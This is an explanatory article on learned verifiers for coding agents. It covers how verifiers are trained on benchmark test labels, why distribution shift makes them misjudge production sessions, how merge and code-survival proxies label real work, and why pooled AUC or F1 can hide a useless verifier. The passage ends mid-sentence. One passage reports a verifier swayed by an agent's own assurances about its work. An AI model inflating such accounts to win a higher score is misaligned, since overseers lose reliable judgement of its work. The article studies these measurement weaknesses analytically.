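# Why coding-agent verifiers trained on benchmarks misjudge production work, and how to measure and reduce the gap

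## What a learned verifier does and how benchmarks train it

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software through tools. The model (the agent's backbone) proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program called the scaffold carries out the action and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the job as finished. A verifier is anything that judges whether the work succeeded, such as a test suite or a human reviewer. A learned verifier is a language model trained to read the record of the agent's work and return a score between 0 and 1.

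Developers build learned verifiers because most real requests come without a test that would settle whether the agent met them. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) gives this reason for training its verifier. But the training data comes mostly from benchmarks, whose tasks do have such tests. The verifier is then used on sessions where a person directs the agent and may judge the result by quite different standards.

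### From a bug report to a score

In an invented example, a user reports that `parse_duration("1h30")` returns one hour instead of ninety minutes. The agent searches the repository for the function, opens the file and finds a regular expression that expects a unit after every number. It writes a short script that reproduces the bug, then changes the expression so that a bare number after the hours counts as minutes. It reruns the script, runs the project's existing tests, and ends with a message that the fix works. The trajectory is the full record of this work, including every message, tool call, tool output and edit. The patch is the resulting change to the code.

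If this were a benchmark task, a further set of tests would now determine whether the patch is correct. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for such agents, consists of real GitHub issues that developers have already fixed. A task counts as resolved if the agent's patch passes the tests that failed on the old code and pass with the developer's fix. The agent doesn't see these tests while it works.

Nobody has written those tests for the user with the duration bug. A learned verifier uses only the trajectory. It reads the request, the edits, the test output and the agent's closing message, and returns a score such as 0.79.

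### Running the code or reading the record

Some verifiers execute code and others only read it. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared one of each on the same attempts. The first used a testing agent trained to write ten new tests per issue. It discarded patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than other patches did, then scored the rest by how many of the new tests they passed. The second was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the task, the trajectory and the patch. The coding agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 human-checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time. Choosing among the 26 with the test-based verifier raised the success rate to 43.7%, and choosing with the model that only read raised it to 42.8%.

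Combining the two methods did better than either alone, reaching 51%, because they fail in different ways. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished a leading correct patch from a leading incorrect one, so many patches tied. For a small share of problems, the testing agent wrote tests that passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The reading verifier's weakness matters more for production work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the patch alone, without the agent's trajectory, the share of its selections that were correct fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though only the patch determines whether the code is correct. They also examined one failed attempt that the verifier had scored as a success, and found that the passages with the highest attention weights were the agent's assurances that it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases.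 Attention weights are weak evidence about what drives a prediction, and the drop could also be because trajectories contain test output and error messages that bear directly on correctness. Still, a verifier that relies on how an agent describes its work can misjudge that work when the agent or its user changes.

Verifiers also differ in what they judge. An outcome verifier gives one verdict on a finished attempt. A process verifier judges individual steps, for example by comparing several possible next actions before the agent takes one. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) notes that an outcome verifier arrives too late to guide any intermediate action, while a step-by-step verifier can improve local decisions but requires extra computation to generate and score alternatives throughout the run. The categories can overlap. Hu and Chong classify their own model as a process verifier because it describes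 the mistakes in a trajectory, although its final answer is a YES or NO about the outcome.

Some verifiers of this sort need no special training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method that uses an unmodified language model to compare candidate trajectories in pairs, then submits the winner of the resulting tournament.

### The training recipe

The common recipe for a learned outcome verifier comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, and each task has a working environment and tests.

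Pan and colleagues first collected trajectories by running agents on the tasks. Some agents used commercial models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and others used a smaller open model that the team had fine-tuned. They then labeled the trajectories using only the unit tests, counting a trajectory as a success if its patch passed and as a failure otherwise. This gave 443 successes from the commercial models and 875 from their own. They added an equal number of failures, for 2,636 trajectories in all.

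The developers then show a language model each trajectory, ask whether the assistant did the job, and adjust the model's weights so that it answers YES for the successes and NO for the failures. Pan and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to decide whether the assistant "successfully resolved the user's request", and they list edge cases and errors among the things to consider. But the right answer in training is YES exactly when the tests passed, so the model learns to predict test results.

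The last step turns the answer into a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software usually reports the natural logarithm of that probability. Write l_yes and l_no for the log-probabilities of the two answers. The score is then

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose l_yes is −0.3 and l_no is −1.6 for the duration bug. Then exp(−0.3) is about 0.741 and exp(−1.6) is about 0.202, so the score is 0.741 / 0.943, or about 0.79. The model assigns the remaining probability, roughly 6%, to other tokens, which the formula leaves out. The score depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 1.3 here.

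The formula guarantees only that the score falls between 0 and 1, so 0.79 may not mean a 79% chance that the fix is good. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a verifier whose score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60% chance of being right. Such a verifier might still rank attempts well.

### What developers do with the scores

Developers put scores to four main uses:

- In best-of-N selection, the agent attempts a task N times and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest score.
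- In early stopping, the agent makes its attempts one after another and stops at the first whose score clears a threshold.
- In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that training pushes the agent to increase, and the verifier then goes by the name of reward model.
- In training-data selection, the developer scores a stock of recorded trajectories and fine-tunes an agent on the best of them.

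Pan and colleagues intended their verifier for best-of-N selection. With sixteen attempts per task, it raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the sixteen attempts was correct on 42.8% of tasks, so a perfect selector would have raised success by about twice as much.

Those numbers are now out of date, but the method is still in use. Jain and colleagues adopted the YES/NO formula in April 2025. That same year OpenHands, which develops an open-source scaffold, released a learned verifier that it calls a critic. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), OpenHands derived the critic's training targets from the final unit-test result and spread them back over the steps of the run. In December 2025 Shum and colleagues applied the formula to a 30-billion-parameter model, after testing different amounts and mixtures of training data. Best-of-N selection with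 their verifier, SWE-RM, raised one strong open agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

The verifiers of 2026 are more varied. SWE-CRITIX, from October, writes an analysis of the trajectory before giving its verdict. Hu and Chong report that training raised its accuracy from 57% to 78% on 43,445 trajectories from issues it had not seen. But about 66% of those trajectories were successes, so answering YES every time would have scored 66%, and the trained model still missed 36% of the failures. All the training and test trajectories also came from the same scaffold and backbone. The test shows that the verifier works on new issues, but not whether it would work with a new agent or a live user.

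All of these trained verifiers get their labels from unit tests. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main departure from this approach, a second OpenHands critic trained on records of real users at work. A version of that critic trained only on benchmark data did no better than chance on production outcomes.

### How a live session can differ

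A benchmark run usually has one request and one verdict. In a live session, the user with the duration bug might read the patch and reply that `"1h 30"` should also work, and the agent would start again. Wang and colleagues therefore split a production trace (the trajectory of a real session) into segments, each running from one user message to the point where the agent says it has finished. A later segment may overwrite an earlier one's work, and the user's next message may be the only sign of what they thought of the last patch.

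Let x be a trace and y its label, success or failure. In training, the verifier learns to estimate P(y | x), the probability of success given the trace. Its estimates can go wrong when it moves to a new setting, and statisticians classify these problems by which part of the joint distribution of x and y has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, gives the standard definitions.

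Input shift, usually called covariate shift, means that P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a verifier trained on Python libraries might be used to judge a session in a TypeScript web application, where the request is six words long and the tool output is in an unfamiliar format. The trace would get the same label under the benchmark's standard as under the user's, but the verifier may misjudge it because its training data contained few similar traces.

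In base-rate shift, the share of successes P(y) changes, but successes and failures each look the same as before. Suppose the agent succeeds on one request in two in the verifier's training set, but on only one in five in a company's old code base. Because good and bad patches each still look as they did in the benchmark, the verifier ranks traces as well as before, but its scores are too high. For example, a score of 0.79 that was accurate in training meant odds of success of about 3.7:1. The prior odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so the odds for this trace also fall by a factor of four, to about 0.92:1, which makes the accurate score 0.48.

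The meaning of the label shifts when P(y | x) changes, so that the same trace counts as a success in one setting and a failure in the other. Suppose the agent fixes the duration bug by rewriting the whole parsing module. The hidden tests pass, so the benchmark records a success, but the user rejects the patch because they wanted a one-line change that a colleague could review quickly. The literature calls this concept shift or concept drift, and uses "label shift" for a change in base rates.

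A change in meaning is the hardest of the three to repair. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points to the extreme case, in which every label flips. The inputs look the same as before, but the old and new tasks contradict each other, so studying the traces would not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that information about such a change has to come from outside the model, possibly from newly labelled examples. A balanced training set or a wider range of programming languages would not supply that information.

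A single deployment can combine several of these cases. The company with the old code base may also have terse users and strict reviewers, and a verifier's benchmark results are weak evidence of how well it will handle any of them. Whether a score that works on benchmark runs still works on live sessions is therefore an empirical question for anyone who wants to rely on such a verifier.

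## Getting success labels from production sessions

To find out whether a verifier works on production sessions, a team needs some whose outcomes it already knows. Production sessions have no hidden tests, so the team has to infer the outcomes from later events, such as whether the project accepted the code or what the user wrote next. Such an event is an outcome proxy, meaning an indirect sign of whether the session succeeded.

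Wang and colleagues took their proxies from pull requests. A pull request proposes changes to a project's shared code as a set of commits, which are saved batches of edits. Git, the program that tracks commits, gives each one a unique identifier. Someone with authority over the project either merges the pull request or closes it unmerged.

### From conversations to labelled segments

The procedure first splits each conversation into segments, so that a failed attempt and a later successful one can get different labels. OpenHands logs each call to the language model with a timestamp, the messages the model received and its reply. Wang and colleagues sort these calls by time and start a new segment when the message history no longer continues the previous one (for example, because the scaffold has condensed old messages to save space) or when the agent's set of tools changes. A segment ends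 when the agent calls its "finish" tool. In the rare cases where the tool records are missing, a final answer with no further tool calls marks the end.

Next, Wang and colleagues link pull requests to commits and commits to segments. An agent's tool output may mention many commits that the agent didn't make, so the team looks for signs that the agent created a commit: git's confirmation of a new commit, git's message that it moved a branch forward to newer commits, or a line that names OpenHands as co-author. They then match the commit identifiers against the pull request's list of commits, accepting either the full 40 characters or a prefix of at least seven.

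If the evidence for a link is ambiguous, they leave the segment unlabelled. This reduces coverage, but a wrong link would base the segment's label on someone else's code. Some wrong links may still occur, because Git prints the same "moved forward" message when an agent downloads a colleague's commits. A team that copies this procedure should check those cases by hand.

For the merge label, every segment linked to a pull request gets the same value, which is success if the project merged the pull request and failure if it didn't. If fixing the duration bug takes three segments and the third replaces all the code from the first, the first still counts as a success when the project merges the pull request.

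### Code survival

Code survival is meant to solve this problem by giving each segment credit only for the code that people kept. For a segment s,

survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

Both sums run over the segment's commits c. The denominator counts the lines those commits added or modified, and the numerator counts how many of those lines are in the final merged change. Survival ranges from 0, when none of the lines remain, to 1, when all of them do.

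Suppose the agent makes two commits while fixing the duration bug. The first changes 12 lines in the parser and its tests. The second adds 2 lines of documentation and an unrequested 6-line helper for fractional hours. In the next segment, the user asks the agent to remove the helper, and the project then merges the rest. The survival of the original segment is (12 + 2) / (12 + 2 + 6) = 0.7.

The formula pools the lines from all commits, so large commits count for more. Averaging the two commits' survival rates would instead give 0.625. If the second commit had also contained a 400-line generated file that nobody later changed, survival would have been 414 / 420, or about 0.99, even though the user objected to the same code.

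To turn this number into a success or a failure, the team has to pick a cut-off. Wang and colleagues trained some versions of their critic to count a segment as a success if at least half its lines survived, and others only if all of them did. The duration segment, at 0.7, counts as a success under the first rule but a failure under the second. Every line survived in at least 3,673 of their 5,349 segments with survival values, so switching between the rules can change at most 31% of the labels.

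Line counts are also a crude measure of whether code works. If a reviewer corrects one wrong line out of twenty, survival is 0.95, even if the code crashed before the correction. Wang and colleagues match lines by file path, type of change and normalized text, so moving a file before the merge would make all of its lines look lost. The formula is also undefined for segments that only delete code, because they have no added or modified lines.

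### Comparing the proxies

Merges and survival are two of the five proxies that a team could realistically use.

| Proxy | What it captures | When it arrives | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request merge | Whether the project accepted the whole change | When someone merges or closes the pull request | Workflow closures, reviewers' own fixes, one label shared by many segments |
| Code survival | How much of a segment's code people kept | At the merge, or at the commit if measured there | Light scrutiny, moved files, small but serious bugs |
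| User rating | How satisfied the user was | Right after the segment | Few raters, bugs that appear later |
| Follow-up message | Whether the user objected | With the next message | Changes of mind, silence |
| Maintainer review | Whether someone who knows the project would accept the work | When the team arranges it | Cost, disagreement between reviewers |

A merge is better evidence of success than a rejection is of failure. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects. In 126 of them (35.7%), they found signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and 117 were closed with no visible reason. Even if the agent was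 at fault in every unexplained case, labeling all 353 rejections as failures would be correct only 69% of the time.

Other samples also suggest that rejection often doesn't mean the code was bad. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, a 2026 study of 600 rejected agent pull requests, 38% had received no meaningful human review and only 22% had problems in the code itself. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that Devin, a coding agent, automatically withdraws its own inactive pull requests, which then count as rejections.

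Merges are less noisy, but some depend on human help. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests, and in 56 of them (15.4%) a reviewer had asked for revisions or committed fixes directly. The share varied by agent, from 29 of 49 merges for GitHub Copilot to 1 of 167 for OpenAI Codex. Whether a merge label reflects the agent's work alone can therefore depend on which agent it was.

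A different weakness of survival is that people may keep code because they haven't looked at it closely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 69.9% of its lines survived to the commit, compared with 62.6% when the human and the agent both contributed. But the commits written almost entirely by the agent also introduced about three times as many security warnings per line, according to an automated code scanner, so their higher survival rate may partly reflect less checking.

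Survival figures also depend on what counts as agent code. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agents made and found that 59.4% of all the lines they wrote reached a commit. Excluding lines that the agents later overwrote raises the figure to 65.4%. Neither percentage is comparable with an OpenHands survival score, because the OpenHands formula starts from committed lines and so excludes code that an agent discards before committing. Line matching seems to be a smaller problem. In an audit of 100 deletions of agent code, 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the commit in any form.

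A team could also track the code after the merge. This would catch some late failures. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which a fix followed 3.68% of agent pull requests within 30 days. But the labels would arrive later, and the team would have to make many more choices about measurement. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines after merging and compared agent code with human code in 88 ways. They found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

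User ratings arrive much faster and apply to any kind of work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked OpenHands users for a rating out of five stars after each segment. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, and the average rating was 4.07. Those who gave ratings also tended to send more messages. A rating given within seconds can't reflect a bug the user finds the next day. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks and surface impressions as further sources of noise.

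Follow-up messages are more plentiful than ratings. In Baumann and colleagues' data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users responded to 45.7% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something was broken. People can recognize this pushback reliably, since two annotators agreed on whether it was present in 85 of 90 messages. But the small language model that labelled the full dataset was right in only 79 of 100 test cases, so automating this step adds considerable error.

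The content of the message matters too. Wang and colleagues found that success was 13 percentage points less common when the user asked the agent to undo or remove work, but expressions of frustration made almost no difference. A user may complain about a patch and then merge it, or say nothing and abandon it. For ordinary chatbots, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of follow-up feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

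Review by a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, is the most expensive option but also the most flexible, since a maintainer can judge a plan or an explanation as well as a patch. But one person's verdict is a noisy label, because reviewers disagree. When two of the *SWE-chat* researchers independently scored 90 sessions for overall success from 0 to 100, their intraclass correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean identical scores. The two weren't maintainers of the projects, and a narrower question such as "would you merge this?" might produce more agreement.

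Survival is the best of these options for routinely labelling code changes because it can be traced to a particular segment and needs no extra work from users. Wang and colleagues also chose it as their main proxy, partly because critics trained on survival predicted survival better than critics trained on merges predicted merges. Human review is most useful for checking survival labels and for labelling work that never becomes a commit.

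### Which work has no label

The OpenHands dataset contains 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, but only 5,349 segments (about 4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (about 6%) have a merge label.

These segments aren't a random sample. If they were, even a small number would be fine for testing a verifier. A segment gets a survival label only if the team can trace commits to it, and questions about the code, planning and abandoned attempts usually have none. In *SWE-chat*, 18.2% of user prompts were requests to explain existing code or behaviour, a larger share than requests to write new code. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all of the committed code. A verifier could do well on every segment with a survival label and still be useless for much of the work that gets no label.

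Abandoned attempts are especially important to include because many of them are failures. *SWE-chat* can also miss them, since its logs reach the public repository only when the developer commits something. A language model gave its recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned, went unrecorded and deserved a score of zero.

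The effect on a verifier's measured accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on which failures are missing. The verifier is probably better at spotting failures than the test set suggests if the missing ones are obvious, with crashes and angry users, and probably worse if they are plausible patches that users discarded without complaint.

Unmerged pull requests raise a related problem, because the survival formula compares a segment's code with the final merged change, and Wang and colleagues give no rule for cases without one. Suppose six of ten segments belong to merged pull requests and kept all their code, and the other four belong to pull requests that nobody merged. Dropping those four gives a success rate of 100%, and scoring them as zero gives 60%. Dropping them removes many real failures, but scoring them as zero counts duplicates and inactive pull requests as the agent's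 mistakes. The safest approach is to mark them as a separate group and report the verifier's results both ways.

Statistical methods can stretch a small number of labels, but they don't remove this bias. Chen and colleagues used one called prediction-powered inference to estimate average user satisfaction. They trained a model to predict ratings, applied it to rated and unrated sessions, and used the difference to adjust the average:

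estimate = mean label + λ × (mean prediction on unlabelled − mean prediction on labelled)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track the real labels. Suppose 70% of labelled segments succeeded, and the model's average prediction is 0.65 for labelled segments and 0.60 for unlabelled ones. With λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.65) = 0.65. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method narrowed confidence intervals by almost 40% on average. But the method assumes that labelled and unlabelled segments come from the same distribution. With survival labels, segments often have no label because there was no commit, so the assumption fails.

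### A checklist for the test set

- Split the data by repository if possible, and otherwise by conversation. Several conversations can contribute to one pull request, so a split by conversation may still put parts of the same change in both training and test data. Check as well that no single repository dominates. One project supplied about 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*.

- Record the versions of the backbone and scaffold for every segment. Among the pull requests that Peralta and colleagues collected, projects merged 71% of those by Codex and 54% of those by Devin. In a test set that mixed the two, a verifier could beat chance just by recognizing which agent had done the work.

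- End each trace at the point where the verifier would have to give its score. If the user's next message is part of the input, the verifier may simply be reading the user's verdict.

- Choose the survival cut-off and the rule for unmerged pull requests before looking at any of the verifier's scores.

- Have people check a random sample of all segments, including those with no label. With 200 segments, the margin of error on the success rate is about 7 percentage points either way, provided the segments are independent. At OpenHands' level of coverage, only about 7 of those 200 would have a survival label, so testing whether survival agrees with human judgement requires a second random sample, drawn from the labelled segments. Two people should judge some of the same segments in each sample, to show how far the human labels can be trusted.

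## Measuring how well scores separate success from failure

Once a team has labelled production sessions, it can check whether the verifier scores successes higher than failures. The standard measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of successes the verifier would accept against the share of failures it would accept, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this for radiology, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen normal one.

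### Counting pairs

Suppose a verifier scores six traces. The three successes get 0.92, 0.79 and 0.55, and the three failures get 0.81, 0.55 and 0.30. Pairing each success with each failure gives nine pairs. A pair counts 1 if the success has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

| Success | Against 0.81 | Against 0.55 | Against 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
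| 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1.5 |

The AUC is 6.5 / 9, or about 0.72. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it unchanged.

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a verifier that gives every trace the same score gets exactly 0.5 because every pair ties. An AUC below 0.5 means failures tend to score higher than successes. Reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6, but a small test set can easily produce 0.4 by luck, and if the pattern is real, it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

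### Why accuracy and F1 can hide a useless verifier

Accuracy and F1 both require a threshold that turns scores into yes or no. Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are right. F1 combines precision (the share of yes verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of successes that get a yes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a verifier that answers yes every time. Its recall is 1 and its precision is simply the success rate p, so

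F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If three quarters of the sessions succeeded, a verifier that marks every session as successful has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86. Wang and colleagues report a similar case, in which a benchmark-trained critic had an F1 of 0.85 but an AUC of 0.48 on the same production sessions.

A verifier can have the same F1 as a much worse one. Suppose 75 of 100 sessions succeeded, and a verifier accepts 60 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Its precision is 60 / 65, or 0.92, its recall is 0.80, and its F1 is 0.86. A verifier that accepts every session has the same F1, although it rejects none of the 25 failures and the first verifier rejects 20. Their scores match because F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures. Their AUCs are 0.80 for the first verifier and 0.50 for the one that accepts everything.

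A team that reports F1 should therefore print 2p / (1 + p) beside it.

### When the success rate changes

Suppose the better of those two verifiers is moved from the benchmark to a company where only 20 of 100 sessions succeed. This is a pure base-rate shift, so the verifier still accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. It accepts 16 successes and 16 failures, so only half of its acceptances are correct.

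The shift also ruins the verifier's calibration. The usual measure, calibration error (ECE), sorts traces into bins by score and averages the gap between predicted and observed success:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of traces in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose our verifier gives only two scores, 0.92 when it accepts a session and 0.43 when it rejects one. These scores are accurate on the benchmark, where 60 of the 65 accepted sessions succeeded (92%) and 15 of the 35 rejected ones did (43%). At the company, 16 of the 32 sessions scored 0.92 succeeded (50%), a gap of 0.42. Only 4 of the 68 sessions scored 0.43 succeeded (6%), a gap of 0.37. The ECE is 0.32 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.37, or 0.39.

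| Measure | Benchmark (75% succeed) | Company (20% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| F1 of always answering yes | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.39 |

AUC stays at 0.80 because it compares one success with one failure at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. This makes it the right measure for telling a base-rate shift apart from other problems. But as Hanley and McNeil point out, it doesn't account for the actual proportions of successes and failures or how much harm each kind of error does. Someone deciding whether to trust a verifier's yes needs to know its precision at the success rate in their own work.

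Good calibration doesn't imply good separation either. A verifier that gave every benchmark session a score of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose calibration errors, all around 0.04, were statistically indistinguishable, but one had more than twice the resolution of another, meaning that success rates differed more between its high and low scores.

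When agents rate their own confidence, calibration can likewise improve without AUC improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. AUC had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These agents were judging themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about trained verifiers, but it is a good reason to report both calibration and AUC.

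### Errors in the labels

Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on the full set of 50 customer-service tasks with those on the 26 that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Calibration looked considerably better on the 26 error-free tasks. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks its solution as a failure.

Production labels contain many such errors, and they affect AUC too. Let a be the share of labelled successes that were really failures, and b the share of labelled failures that were really successes. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, then

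measured AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Suppose 30% of the sessions labelled as failures were good work that a project closed for unrelated reasons, and the success labels are all correct. A verifier with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.71. So a verifier's measured AUC can be lower in production than on the benchmark even if it separates good work from bad equally well in both. A team can get rough values for a and b from the human-checked sample in the previous section and use them to estimate how much of the drop comes from the labels.

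### Easy tasks and good attempts

AUC can also be misleadingly high. Benchmark agents often attempt each task several times, and researchers usually compute a pooled AUC, which compares every success with every failure across all tasks. A verifier can score well on this measure by recognizing which tasks are easy, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example with two SWE-bench tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt only by how often the agent solved that task, using no information from the attempt itself, has a pooled AUC of 0.90. Its within-task AUC, which compares only attempts at the same task, is 0.50, because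 all attempts at a task get the same score.

A slight change to the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a verifier gives the nine successes on the easy task 0.90 and the one failure 0.95. On the hard task, it gives the nine failures 0.10 and the one success 0.05. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, only the 81 that pair an easy-task success with a hard-task failure are in the right order. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81, but the within-task AUC is zero. Best-of-ten selection with this verifier would submit a failed attempt on both tasks, while choosing at random would solve one of the two on average.

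The two measures are related by a simple formula:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. It is 18% in the Django example, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the coding corpora that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than one pair in a thousand consisted of two attempts by the same model at the same task. A pooled AUC from a large benchmark therefore barely measures how well a verifier compares attempts at the same task. Scoring each of 80,036 runs by the success rate of the same model's other attempts at that task, with no information about the run itself, gave a pooled AUC of 0.945.

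Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same pattern in 147,002 coding-agent runs. They trained several predictors on the first part of each run, including a small language model fine-tuned on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the language model's within-task AUC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51).

Both studies mainly tested predictors that see only the beginning of a run. A verifier that reads the finished trajectory has more information, but separating success from failure may still be difficult. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the developer's fix overlapped with the agent's edits at the end of each run. Even this measure, which requires knowing the developer's fix, had a within-task AUC of only 0.62.

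Differences between agents can inflate a pooled AUC in the same way. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tested a predictor that combined an agent's ability with a task's difficulty. When every task was assigned the same difficulty, the predictor still had an AUC of 0.715, because stronger agents succeeded more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) explains that difficulty still varies when one agent's runs are compared across tasks, and ability still varies when different agents are compared on one task. A fair test of whether a verifier can judge the work itself therefore compares runs by the same agent on the same task.

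### From within-task AUC to best-of-N

When a verifier chooses between two attempts at a task and only one succeeded, its chance of choosing the success is exactly its within-task AUC. If both succeeded or both failed, the choice doesn't matter. Suppose both attempts succeed on 25% of tasks and exactly one succeeds on another 50%. A verifier with a within-task AUC of 0.65 would then choose a successful attempt on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 57.5% of tasks, compared with 50% for a random choice.

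As the number of attempts grows, the result of best-of-N selection depends more on the highest scores. Shum and colleagues note that a single failed trajectory with a mistakenly high score can change the selection, however well the verifier ranks the rest. They also found two verifiers whose selection gains were almost equal even though their pooled AUCs differed by 0.095. A team that plans to use best-of-N should therefore measure its results directly, at the N it intends to use.

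A score can separate correct from incorrect answers well when all tasks are pooled, but much less well within a single task. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict whether answers to factual questions were correct. The probe was well calibrated and had a high overall AUC, but its AUC within questions was only about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other. Choosing the answer with the highest score did about as well as taking a majority vote, and far worse than a perfect selector.

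A similar within-task AUC can still be somewhat useful for code. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) compared which parts of the model each patch activated, and ranked four attempts per task by how closely each matched the others. In groups with both successes and failures, the AUC was 0.657. Using this ranking to select attempts raised the average success rate from 44.9% to 48.2%.

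Restricting a selection test to mixed-outcome tasks makes sense because no verifier can change the result on the others, but it also makes gains look larger. Only 148 of the 500 tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark test had mixed outcomes over eight attempts, so a gain of 10 percentage points on those tasks is a gain of about 3 points on the whole benchmark. The restriction also doesn't remove differences in difficulty from AUC. Both Django tasks have mixed outcomes, yet a predictor that uses only their success rates gets a pooled AUC of 0.90. Removing those differences requires comparing each success only with failures on the same task.

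### Production requests usually have one attempt

Within-task AUC usually can't be computed for production work, because a user normally asks for something once and the agent makes one attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that w, the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task, is then zero. In that case, even a high pooled AUC can't show whether the verifier's scores reflect anything about the attempt beyond how hard the problem was.

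One remedy is to rerun a sample of production requests several times and have maintainers judge the results. This takes a lot of compute and maintainer time, and it only works for requests that still make sense without the user's later replies. Comparing segments within a conversation takes less effort and keeps the user and repository the same, but it is only an approximation because the request changes from one segment to the next.

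A more practical check is to start with a baseline that doesn't use the agent's work. The team trains a simple model to predict success from the user's request, the repository and the backbone, then tests whether adding the verifier's score improves the prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did something similar with 6,727 runs by 17 models on general agent tasks. Past success rates for the same model and task gave a pooled AUC of 0.894, and adding features of the current run raised it to 0.923. The run features alone gave an AUC of 0.726, but most of their predictive power came from differences between tasks that the success rates already captured.

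For some purposes, recognizing hard requests is useful in itself. If a team has time to review 20 of today's 200 sessions, it may not care whether the verifier picks them because the work is bad or because the request was difficult. But a model that costs much less to run might recognize hard requests equally well.

### How precise is an AUC?

AUC is an estimate from a sample, and small samples make it very imprecise. For an AUC of A, measured on s successes and f failures, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error

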